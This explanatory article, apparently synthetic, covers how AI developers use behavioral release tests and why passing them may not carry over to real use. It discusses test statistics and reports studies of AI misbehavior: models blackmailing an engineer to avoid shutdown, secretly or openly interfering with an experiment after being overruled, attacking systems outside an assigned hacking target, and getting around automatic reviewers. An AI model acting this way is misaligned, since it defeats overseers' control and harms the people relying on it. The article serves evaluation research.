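# Do AI models that pass behavioral release tests behave as well on new samples and in use?

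## What is a behavioral release gate, and what does a pass show?

A behavioral release gate is one or more tests of an AI model's behavior, rather than its capability, that the model must pass before its developer releases it. The tests typically cover flattery, deception, help with crimes, and hateful or sexual content. The developer runs them to learn about the replies the public will get. How much the results show about those replies depends on where the test prompts came from and what the developer did after seeing earlier results.

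### Training, updates and testing

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. This first stage, pre-training, makes the model fluent and gives it a store of facts, but its conduct as an assistant comes mostly from post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It first fine-tunes the pre-trained model on examples of ideal replies, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

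Here, a model update means a new round of post-training for a product already in use. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in roughly its first year. Each could combine many small changes that staff had tested one at a time. The developer also has to test the combined model, because changes may do badly together even if each did well alone. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a team that doesn't test before release finds problems only after users have met them, and each repair can cause a new failure elsewhere.

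Suppose a developer wants to avoid releasing model updates that flatter users. Staff write 400 test prompts. In one, a user describes a plan to leave a salaried job and put all their savings into selling ice sculptures by post, and asks for an opinion. The updated model replies that the plan is bold and that the user should trust their instincts. A grader, which may be a person but is more often another AI model with written instructions, then labels the reply. In this test, the grader fails any reply that praises a plan but omits a serious flaw, so this reply fails. The model fails on 28 of the 400 prompts, or 7%. The developer decided beforehand not to release any version with a failure rate of 5% or more, so it holds this update back. After further training, a second version fails on 16 prompts, or 4%, and is released.

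The 400 prompts are the gate set, the failure rate is the gated metric (the pass rate would serve equally well), and the 5% rule makes the test a gate. The pass shows only that this version, on these prompts and under this grader, failed less than one time in 20. It does not show that 4% of real replies will be flattering. The production rate is how often a behavior occurs in real use after release, and developers usually give it per 100,000 model replies. It could be far below 4% here, because few people ask a chatbot about ice sculptures by post. It could also be higher, if flattery occurs mostly in situations that the staff did not think of.

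Graders also make mistakes. GPT‑5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content on one of OpenAI's tests, against 0.943 for its predecessor. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document OpenAI published with the model, explains that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and that OpenAI's policies allow such translations. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that staff checked the model's failures by hand and found that the overwhelming majority were either grader errors or not egregious. A difference of a few points between two versions may therefore come from the grader rather than the model.

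### Developers rarely publish the pass mark

Few release rules like the 5% rule in the example are public. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, gave two in the December 2025 version of its safety framework. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. It also had to meet a lenient limit on dishonesty, a rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) still required evaluations before public release, but it dropped both thresholds and made the final decision "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

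Google says that Gemini 3.7 Flash "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, but doesn't give the thresholds. It publishes its other automated safety results only as changes from the previous model, so people outside the company can't calculate a failure rate from them. For instance, the model scored 1.17 percentage points worse on text safety and 0.48 points better on safety across languages.

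OpenAI has said more about which tests can block a release than about what scores would block one. In May 2025 it said that its blocking evaluations had mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, and that it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the April 2025 GPT‑4o update, which it withdrew within days. It then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it had only proxy measurements or staff impressions to go on, so a gate in this sense does not need a numerical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had also added alignment evaluations that can block broad use of a model by its own staff.

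Most of the numbers that people quote as gate results are therefore safety scores that informed a release, and the term "gated metric" describes them only loosely. When OpenAI reports a score of 0.822 on harassment, an outsider cannot tell how close the model came to failing, or whether any score on that test would have stopped its release.

### Kinds of test set

The simplest gate set is a fixed list of standard prompts that staff reuse for every version. Because the prompts stay the same, staff can compare versions, and a sudden fall in the score points to a change in the model or the grader. OpenAI found that its "Standard" evaluations for disallowed content had become relatively saturated, meaning that recent models passed nearly everything. A saturated list can still reveal a bad regression, but staff can no longer use it to rank two good models. A score near 100% also doesn't show how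 often the model will fail in production, because the list doesn't contain prompts in the proportions that users send them.

OpenAI's replacement is a harder set called Production Benchmarks. The conversations come from real use but are not a fair sample of it, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes these as production prompts that had previously induced misbehavior. The score is the share of replies that do not break the company's content policies. OpenAI tests the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards used in the product. The company repeatedly says in its system cards that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

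The GPT‑5.5 card illustrates how much failure rates can differ between test prompts and ordinary use. On the harassment prompts in the Production Benchmarks, the pass rate rose from 0.706 for GPT‑5.1 Thinking to 0.822 for GPT‑5.5, so GPT‑5.5 still broke the policy on about 18% of prompts. From ordinary conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT‑5.5's replies would count as potential violations of the same policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, but they can both be right because the benchmark collects known difficult cases rather than sampling typical use.

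Challenging prompts can show whether a new model does better than the last one on cases already known to be hard. Even this comparison tends to favor the new model. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It says GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol were expected to score lower than GPT‑6 Astra because the attacks had been designed to break earlier models. A new model that was no safer overall, but failed in different cases, would also do well on a list of its predecessors' failures. The comparison also doesn't reliably predict behavior in real use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the production rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The challenging prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as many as expected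 by chance.

OpenAI tests factual accuracy in much the same way, using conversations in which users had flagged an error. It warns readers to expect much higher error rates on these conversations than in production.

Some failures appear only after a long exchange, and fixed prompts can't adapt to the model's replies. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI uses a simulated user that responds to what the model writes. The grader checks every model reply, which can reveal advice that gradually gets worse and that single prompts would miss. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with policy, so a conversation with one dangerous reply out of twenty can still score 95%. Its multi-turn jailbreak test is much stricter, and a model passes only if it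 withstands every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, the model would pass 99% of the time against one attempt and about 86% of the time against fifteen.

A developer can estimate a production rate only from a sample of ordinary traffic. The developer draws conversations at random from real use, removes identifying details and has a grader label the replies. After release, the grader labels the new model's own replies. Before release, the developer can have the unreleased model write the next reply in recorded conversations, a method called deployment simulation. Either way, the estimate applies only to the traffic sampled. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business accounts, access through OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with file attachments.

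Random samples also tend to miss rare events. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, but a behavior at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. That is far too many if the behavior is helping with a weapon. Developers therefore keep the deliberately difficult test sets, even though those sets do not measure how often a behavior occurs.

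### Why a pass may not carry over

One problem is that every gate set is finite. In the invented example, the second version failed 16 of 400 prompts, or 4%. Even if those 400 were drawn at random from a much larger pool of similar prompts, the failure rate in the pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6.4%, so it could be above the 5% limit. The pool also contains only the kinds of prompts that somebody thought to write or collect.

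Developers also see the results and act on them. Suppose ten candidate versions all have a true failure rate of 6%. Because a model's replies vary from one run to the next, their scores on 400 prompts will scatter by up to about a point, and there is a fair chance that at least one will score under 5%. If the developer releases that version, it has passed by luck. This can happen without any cheating, and the released version is no less prone to flattery than the others.

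Targeted repair has a similar effect. When a version fails, developers naturally read the failing replies, work out what they have in common and add training examples that correct it. The model may learn the general lesson, such as to mention serious flaws in any plan, or it may learn something much narrower about business plans with certain wording. Both outcomes produce the same higher score on the gate set.

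Developers sometimes disclose that a test overlaps with training. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Both test sets were portions of the data OpenAI had used for training, and it stated that the scores do not represent the model's ability to generalize to new attacks. Six months later, for GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data, and it built several of its alignment tests after training had ended. Scores on such tests are better evidence that what a model learned generalizes, but OpenAI cautions that zero failures on them would not show that Astra respects every restriction elsewhere.

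A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. New prompts do not solve this problem if they still look like test prompts. They do help against selection and targeted repair, but only until staff read the failures and train against them, at which point those prompts become part of the gate set.

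## How is the gap defined and calculated?

To find out where a gap comes from, a developer needs four failure rates for the same model and the same behavior:

- G, the failure rate on the gate set.
- F, the failure rate on fresh prompts written to the same recipe, meaning new cases from the same instructions, with the same filters and the same grader.
- R, the failure rate when the model writes the next reply in recorded user conversations (deployment simulation).
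- D, the failure rate in real use after release.

The difference between real use and the gate then splits into three parts:

D − G = (F − G) + (R − F) + (D − R)

The equation is true of any four numbers, since F and R cancel out. It is useful because the two quantities in each bracket differ mainly in one way. F − G compares two sets of the same kind, only one of which could have influenced training or the choice of version, so it includes the overfitting gap and any accidental difference in difficulty between the sets. R − F is the effect of moving from test prompts to what users send. Evaluation awareness also mostly affects this term, since fresh prompts still look like tests. D − R covers differences between the replay and the live product, such as tools that respond differently or topics that became popular after the recording. Williams and colleagues divide this term into errors from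 the replay software and errors from out-of-date conversations.

In the invented flattery example, the second version failed on 4% of the gate set (G). Suppose it also fails on 7% of fresh prompts (F), 0.3% of replayed conversations (R) and 0.4% of real replies (D). D − G is −3.6 percentage points, so the model looks better in use than it did at the gate. F − G is +3 points, which may well be overfitting, but D − G doesn't show this increase because the 6.7-point drop from F to R outweighs it. A failure rate that is lower in production than at the gate is therefore not evidence that the gate result was sound.

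The four rates must also come from the same model under the same settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful, then asked it questions that gave it a chance to seek more resources or influence than its task needed. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it declined about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 points less often. If a developer ran the gate with reasoning on and sold the product with it off, the gap could be large without any overfitting.

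### When the gate set is hard on purpose

If the gate set consists of challenging prompts, R − F becomes very large. For GPT‑5.2 and hateful content, D − G is about −2.1 points, and it would stay at about that value if the production rate doubled. Because staff chose the prompts for their difficulty, a developer can't compare the two rates directly and can only compare how each changes from one version to the next.

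One way to do this is to calculate the carried-over share, the log change in production divided by the log change on the gate:

carried-over share = log(D_new / D_old) / log(G_new / G_old)

Logarithms put the two changes on the same scale, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts the same as a fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000. A share of 1 means both rates changed by the same factor. A share of 0 means the production rate did not change, and a negative share means the two rates moved in opposite directions.

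Williams and colleagues published enough figures to calculate the carried-over share for hate and sexual content. From GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.2, the failure rate on the challenging prompts for hate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, a factor of 7.6. The production rate fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, a factor of 2.1, so the carried-over share was about 0.37. If the share had been 1, the production rate would have fallen to about 5 per 100,000. For sexual content, the failure rate on the challenging prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9% while the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, so the share was about −0.98.

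Williams and colleagues use the same relationship without giving it this name. To predict GPT‑5.4's production rates from its scores on challenging prompts, they took three earlier models and fitted a line for each category of content:

log(production rate) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

The slope α is in effect a carried-over share estimated from several versions at once. The constant β absorbs the difference in levels.

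The share is unreliable when the gate result has barely changed, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. It is also undefined if a model has no failures, since zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to every failure count and 1 to every reply count, so zero failures in 500 replies becomes 0.5 in 501, or about 0.1%. The share then depends partly on the size of the test set.

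The calculated gap also depends on which versions are compared. If staff built the gate set from prompts on which the old version had failed, comparing a new version with those recorded failures exaggerates the improvement on the gate and makes the carried-over share too low. Replies vary from run to run, so some of the failures were bad luck, and even the old version would do better if it answered the same prompts again. Kaplan faced a similar problem after choosing the two kinds of behavior, out of seven, that had shifted most in a preliminary run, and dealt with it by writing new questions. On one of the two, the first questions had shown a drop of about 18 points after harmful training, and the new questions showed a drop of 12. The first estimate had a range of roughly 7 to 30 points, so the shrinkage could be chance, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a result for being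 large.

A share below 1 does not prove overfitting either. The update may have fixed the kind of failure that hard prompts provoke, while most failures in ordinary use are of another kind. Fresh prompts can help distinguish between these explanations, provided staff select them for difficulty in the same way as the originals. If F fell by the same factor as G, the improvement was real for hard prompts but smaller for ordinary ones. If F fell much less than G, overfitting is a more likely explanation.

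### Correcting for harder fresh prompts

Fresh prompts may simply be harder than the old ones, a possibility that also arose when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The usual correction is to run both sets on an older model that nobody tuned to the gate. Any difference for that model should come from difficulty or chance, so the developer subtracts it:

corrected gap = (F_new − G_new) − (F_old − G_old)

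The method comes from research on contamination, the leakage of test questions into a model's training data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions with their accuracy on paraphrases. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Without a correction, every model would have looked contaminated. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the difference for an uncontaminated Llama 2 model, then checked the method on models whose training history was known. The corrected difference averaged 19 points for eight models that had trained on the test questions, and was −1 point for two that had trained only on the benchmark's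 legitimate training questions.

The same study also shows why fresh prompts should be new cases rather than rewordings. For models that had trained on the paraphrases, the original-minus-paraphrase comparison gave −9 points, which gives no sign of that training. When Xiao and Cheng compared the paraphrases with newly written questions instead, the effect was 33 points.

The corrected gap can depend heavily on the choice of older model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) used AI models to rewrite the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and ran 14 models on both sets. On a scale from 0 (full compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (refusal), the average score on English prompts was 0.06 lower on the new set. But GPT‑4o's score fell by 0.02, Llama 3 8B's fell by 0.09 and Llama 3.3 70B's rose by 0.03. Subtracting GPT‑4o's drop from Kimi K2's drop of 0.19 leaves 0.17, while subtracting Llama 3 8B's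 leaves 0.10. Neither figure would show that Kimi K2's developer had tuned it to the 2024 prompts, because the rewriting also changed how the requests were made, for example by adding appeals to authority, and models may respond differently to such changes.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) run about 20 reference models, rather than one older model, on both the original benchmark and a new one. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its new score. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark and 72% on the original. The curve predicts 37% on the original, so the excess is 35 points. To test the method, they deliberately trained models on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. It detected 98% of the models whose improvement did not extend to new questions of the same kind. Those were capability benchmarks, and the relationship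 between scores may be less regular for behavioral release tests. The curve is still better than simple subtraction because it allows harder prompts to affect weak and strong models differently.

Developers can't easily be sure that an older model is clean. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found public base models (models that have had only pre-training) that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. If the older model also had practice on the gate set, subtracting its difference removes part of the overfitting that the developer is looking for. *Excess Separability* (2026), which covers a related correction for difficulty, recommends reference models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data. Such models can be scarce. In one collection of 12 models, Xiao and Cheng found none old enough to count as clean for 9 of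 11 benchmarks. The task is easier for a developer with a private gate set, who knows when staff wrote the prompts and which of its models came earlier. The developer should still avoid a model whose failures supplied the prompts, because that model's G is too high, for the reason given above, and this makes the corrected gap too large.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 500 gate prompts and writes 500 fresh ones. It runs the new model and an older, untuned model on both sets, with one reply per prompt.

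| | Gate set | Fresh prompts | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10 failures (2%) | 45 failures (9%) | 7 points | ±2.8 |
| Old model | 100 failures (20%) | 115 failures (23%) | 3 points | ±5.1 |
| Corrected gap | | | 4 points | ±5.8 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides the formulas for the margins. The standard error of a failure rate p on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the new model, this is 0.63 points on the gate set and 1.28 points on the fresh prompts. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 1.42 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of 2.8 points. The corrected gap combines four failure rates, so its margin includes all four standard errors.

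The new model did 7 points worse on the fresh prompts and the old model did 3 points worse, which leaves a corrected gap of 4 points. The range for the corrected gap is −1.8 to 9.8 points. Because that includes zero, the corrected gap is not established, even though the new model's 7-point gap alone is much too large to be chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the old model, because a failure rate near 20% varies more from sample to sample than one near 2%. By the same formulas, the developer would need about 2,150 prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true corrected gap of 4 points.

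The developer also hasn't shown that there is no overfitting. For a result like this, Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change is still possible, using the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval. Here the interval runs from −0.9 to 8.9 points, so the developer can rule out little except a corrected gap of more than about 9 points.

The result also depends on whether failure rates are compared by subtraction or division. Subtraction is appropriate if harder prompts add the same number of points to every model's failure rate. Division is appropriate if they multiply every model's rate by the same factor. The old model's rate rose by a factor of 1.15 and the new model's by a factor of 4.5. The second factor is 3.9 times the first (95% range about 1.9 to 8.0), which would count as evidence of overfitting if division is the right comparison. Results from one older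 model aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. A developer could choose between subtraction and division before seeing the results, or run several older models with different failure rates and see how the fresh prompts affect each of them, as Dekoninck and colleagues do.

### Pairs, variants and repeated replies

When two versions answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller margin of error. Suppose an old version fails on 30 of 500 prompts and a new one fails on 15, including 12 that the old version also failed. Treating the results as two separate samples gives an improvement of 3 points with a margin of 2.6. Pairing them by prompt reduces the margin to 1.8, because most of the new version's failures are on prompts that the old version also failed, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible. It is possible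 with replayed conversations, because both versions can answer the same ones, but not in production, where each version gets different conversations.

Pairing cannot reduce the margin on F − G for a single model, because the gate set and the fresh set contain different prompts. It can reduce the margin on the corrected gap, because the old and new models answer the same prompts in both sets. But even if the old model also failed every prompt that the new model failed, the margin in the worked example would shrink only from 5.8 points to about 4.5, which is still more than the 4-point gap.

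Including variants of one prompt makes the true margin wider than the simple formula gives. A gate set of 500 prompts might consist of 100 scenarios in five wordings each. If a model always treats the five wordings alike, the set contains only 100 independent observations, and the true margin is more than twice the simple one. If both sets in the worked example were built like this, the new model's gap would be 7 points with a margin of about 6.2. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which widens the margin according to how similar the results within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the simple one. Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings each and calculated the margins by resampling whole questions, which avoids treating the 180 prompts as independent observations.

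A model can also give different replies to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. A grader labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the label based on all 20 replies in 92.5% of cases.

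*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts. With three replies per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Sampling 20 to 100 replies per prompt revealed intermittent failures that the shorter test had missed, and models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in how often they failed. Broadwater concludes that tests with few replies systematically underestimate risk. This is true of individual prompts, since a model that fails a prompt 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row. But a test with few replies per prompt can still estimate the average failure rate accurately if it uses many prompts. If a model fails each of 500 prompts 10% of the time, one reply to each will produce about 50 failures, the correct 10%.

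Repeated replies are therefore most useful when staff draw conclusions about particular prompts. After a targeted repair, a single passing reply to a prompt that failed last time is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a prompt that fails half the time has an even chance of passing without any repair. For estimating an average rate, adding prompts usually helps more than adding replies. Miller gives an example in which prompts range evenly from always failing to never failing. Two replies per prompt instead of one cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More replies can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, since this can change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

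A developer can check its noise estimate by running the same model twice. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On the questions about seeking resources and influence, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI grader, so for these two small models, adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better grader.

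### Rare behaviors

The simple formula doesn't work when a model has no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it also gives intervals that are too narrow for small test sets. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate near 0% and 100%. For 10 failures in 500, the simple formula gives a range of 0.8% to 3.2%, and the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%.

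By the rule of three, if none of n independent replies fails, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no failures only about 5% of the time. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. After a perfect score on 500 prompts, the developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.6%, or 600 per 100,000. If 50 of the prompts are in Spanish, the limit for Spanish is about 6%.

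To show that a rate is below 10 per 100,000, a developer needs about 30,000 replies without a failure. Sampling 60 replies to each of 500 prompts would produce 30,000 replies, but the result would apply only to those prompts.

Detecting a change in a rare behavior takes far more data. Suppose a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and a developer wants to know whether an update has raised this to 15. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a true increase and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For two separate samples, Miller's formula becomes:

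n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.00010 and p₂ = 0.00015, the developer needs about n = 785,000 replies from each version. The samples would contain about 78 and 118 failures. Detecting a 1.5-fold fall, from 10 to 6.7 per 100,000, would take about 1.2 million replies per version, because there are fewer failures to count.

Finding new kinds of misbehavior is a different problem because nobody knows in advance what to count. Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in their audit. With about 700,000 production replies, they could be reasonably sure of catching any kind more common than 2.86 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases and would rarely see fewer than 10.

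These sample sizes assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies, it adds about 10 false failures per 100,000, so a true increase from 10 to 15 looks like an increase from 20 to 25. The developer would then need about 1.4 million replies per version to detect the increase, and the measured rate would still be far too high.

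## What happened when new tests were written after a fix?

In the cases published in 2026, training that nearly eliminated a behavior on one test sometimes reduced misbehavior on very different tests too, but not always. The evidence conflicts most over GPT‑6 Astra, which did far better than the previous model on OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its assigned target, but worse on a related test by a government institute. None of these cases isolates F − G, the difference in results between fresh prompts and gate prompts of the same kind, because the new tests differed from the old ones in more than their prompts.

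### Removing blackmail from Claude

Anthropic has come closest to a controlled experiment. In 2025 it reported that, in fictional workplace scenarios, models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. These scenarios are honeypots, tests that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypots the model had tools such as email and acted alone.

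The researchers then compared several ways of training the behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic finished pre-training this model before publishing the scenarios, so the pre-training data could not have included descriptions of them. The researchers mainly measured the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's average rate was 22% before this training.

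To create training material much like the test, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new replies with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and almost three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

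Another set of training data looked quite unlike the test. In these chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant only advises them. Its advice follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these chats reduced misbehavior on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies had.

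A developer who looked only at the honeypots could not have told the two resulting models apart. They differed on an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehavior, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies did not reduce misbehavior on these held-out measures. They consider such training risky because most of the problem remains but the test no longer reveals it.

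This result also shows a limit of fresh prompts. The training data contained scenarios similar to the honeypots but not the honeypots themselves, so the 1% rate already came from prompts the model had not trained on. More blackmail scenarios written the same way would probably have given a similarly low rate, and F − G would have been close to zero even though the model had learned something narrow. The developer needed to test different situations to find that out.

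Training on different material was not enough by itself. For the advice data, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out this step, the honeypot rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because a released model goes through much more training after such a fix.

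Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Of these, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on near-copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, for which Anthropic used the broader methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the released models differ in many other ways.

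### New scenarios for released models

Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other organizations later wrote new scenarios and ran them on models from six developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model works as an agent on a fictional AI research project. It has objected to an experiment, its manager has overruled it, and it has enough access to interfere with the run. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. GPT‑5.5 then sorted the transcripts by whether the model had complied, refused, interfered openly or interfered secretly.

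None of the five Claude models interfered secretly in a combined 100 runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs, which shows that the scenario could provoke secret interference. But the Claude models often blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11, Opus 4.5 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2.

Opus 4.5 openly overrode a manager in 8 of 20 runs. This does not contradict its 0% on the honeypots, because openly overriding a manager is a different and milder failure than blackmail. The rate also probably overestimates how often the model would fail in similar situations. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, which raises the failure rate just as choosing challenging prompts does, and Opus 4.5 was one of the models they used to refine this scenario. With only 20 runs,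 the 95% range is about 22% to 61%.

The study included no Claude model from before the fix, so the corrected gap cannot be calculated. Running the same scenario on Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would show whether Anthropic's training had reduced this kind of interference or left it unchanged. The new scenario does show that the original honeypots missed a common way these models exceed their authority.

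### OpenAI's tests of GPT‑6 Astra

In mid-2026, several AI systems that had been asked only to complete a cybersecurity test attacked real systems outside it. One case, in July, involved OpenAI models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra on September 3, it called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and supported the claim partly with a new test based on the incident.

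The test uses ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of capture-the-flag problems, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Hard ExploitGym problems had been central to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and placed a second flag in nearby infrastructure outside the assigned target. Getting this flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing.

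At the highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, GPT‑5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48.2% for Sol and describes its scores as the maximum at any effort. That maximum should be at least 55.4%, so the two figures must come from different runs, model versions or scoring rules. Both are far above Astra's 0%.

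OpenAI gives percentages for the test but not the number of runs. Its report that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases on the same problems suggests at least about 400 runs, since a single case in fewer runs would round to a higher percentage. With no attacks in 400 independent runs, the rule of three would put the true attack rate below about 0.75%. This limit applies only to similar problems and the two services OpenAI planted, and it is too low if many runs repeated the same few problems.

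OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, summarized the honeypot results without discussing whether OpenAI had trained Astra on anything like the test. OpenAI addressed this on September 9 in a revised system card. According to the card, OpenAI developed the honeypot after the Hugging Face incident and did not build training exercises to imitate either. Astra's training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and OpenAI presents the honeypot as a test of whether that training generalizes.

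OpenAI built two other tests after Astra's training had ended, so the training could not have targeted them. In one, an automatic reviewer has just refused a command, and the model fails if it retries a similar command or finds a way around the reviewer. In the other, the obstacle is something such as an access error or a content warning. Astra's failure rate was zero on the first test. On the second, it was 19%, compared with 64% for Sol. The second result is strong evidence that Astra improved on unfamiliar tests, but also that a problem remains.

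The table compares these results with those from other tests of whether the two models exceed their authority or deceive people. All figures are failure rates, and the first five come from OpenAI. Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, ran the sixth test on a near-final version of Astra.

| Test | Relation to training | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second flag near a hard hacking problem | Written after the incident; no training exercises built to match | 55.4% | 0% |
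| Refusal by an automatic reviewer | Written after training | 5% | 0% |
| Access errors and warnings | Written after training | 64% | 19% |
| Improper instructions on a message board for agents | Revised repeatedly to provoke failures | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks, with the default rules on asking for approval | Astra trained to follow such rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
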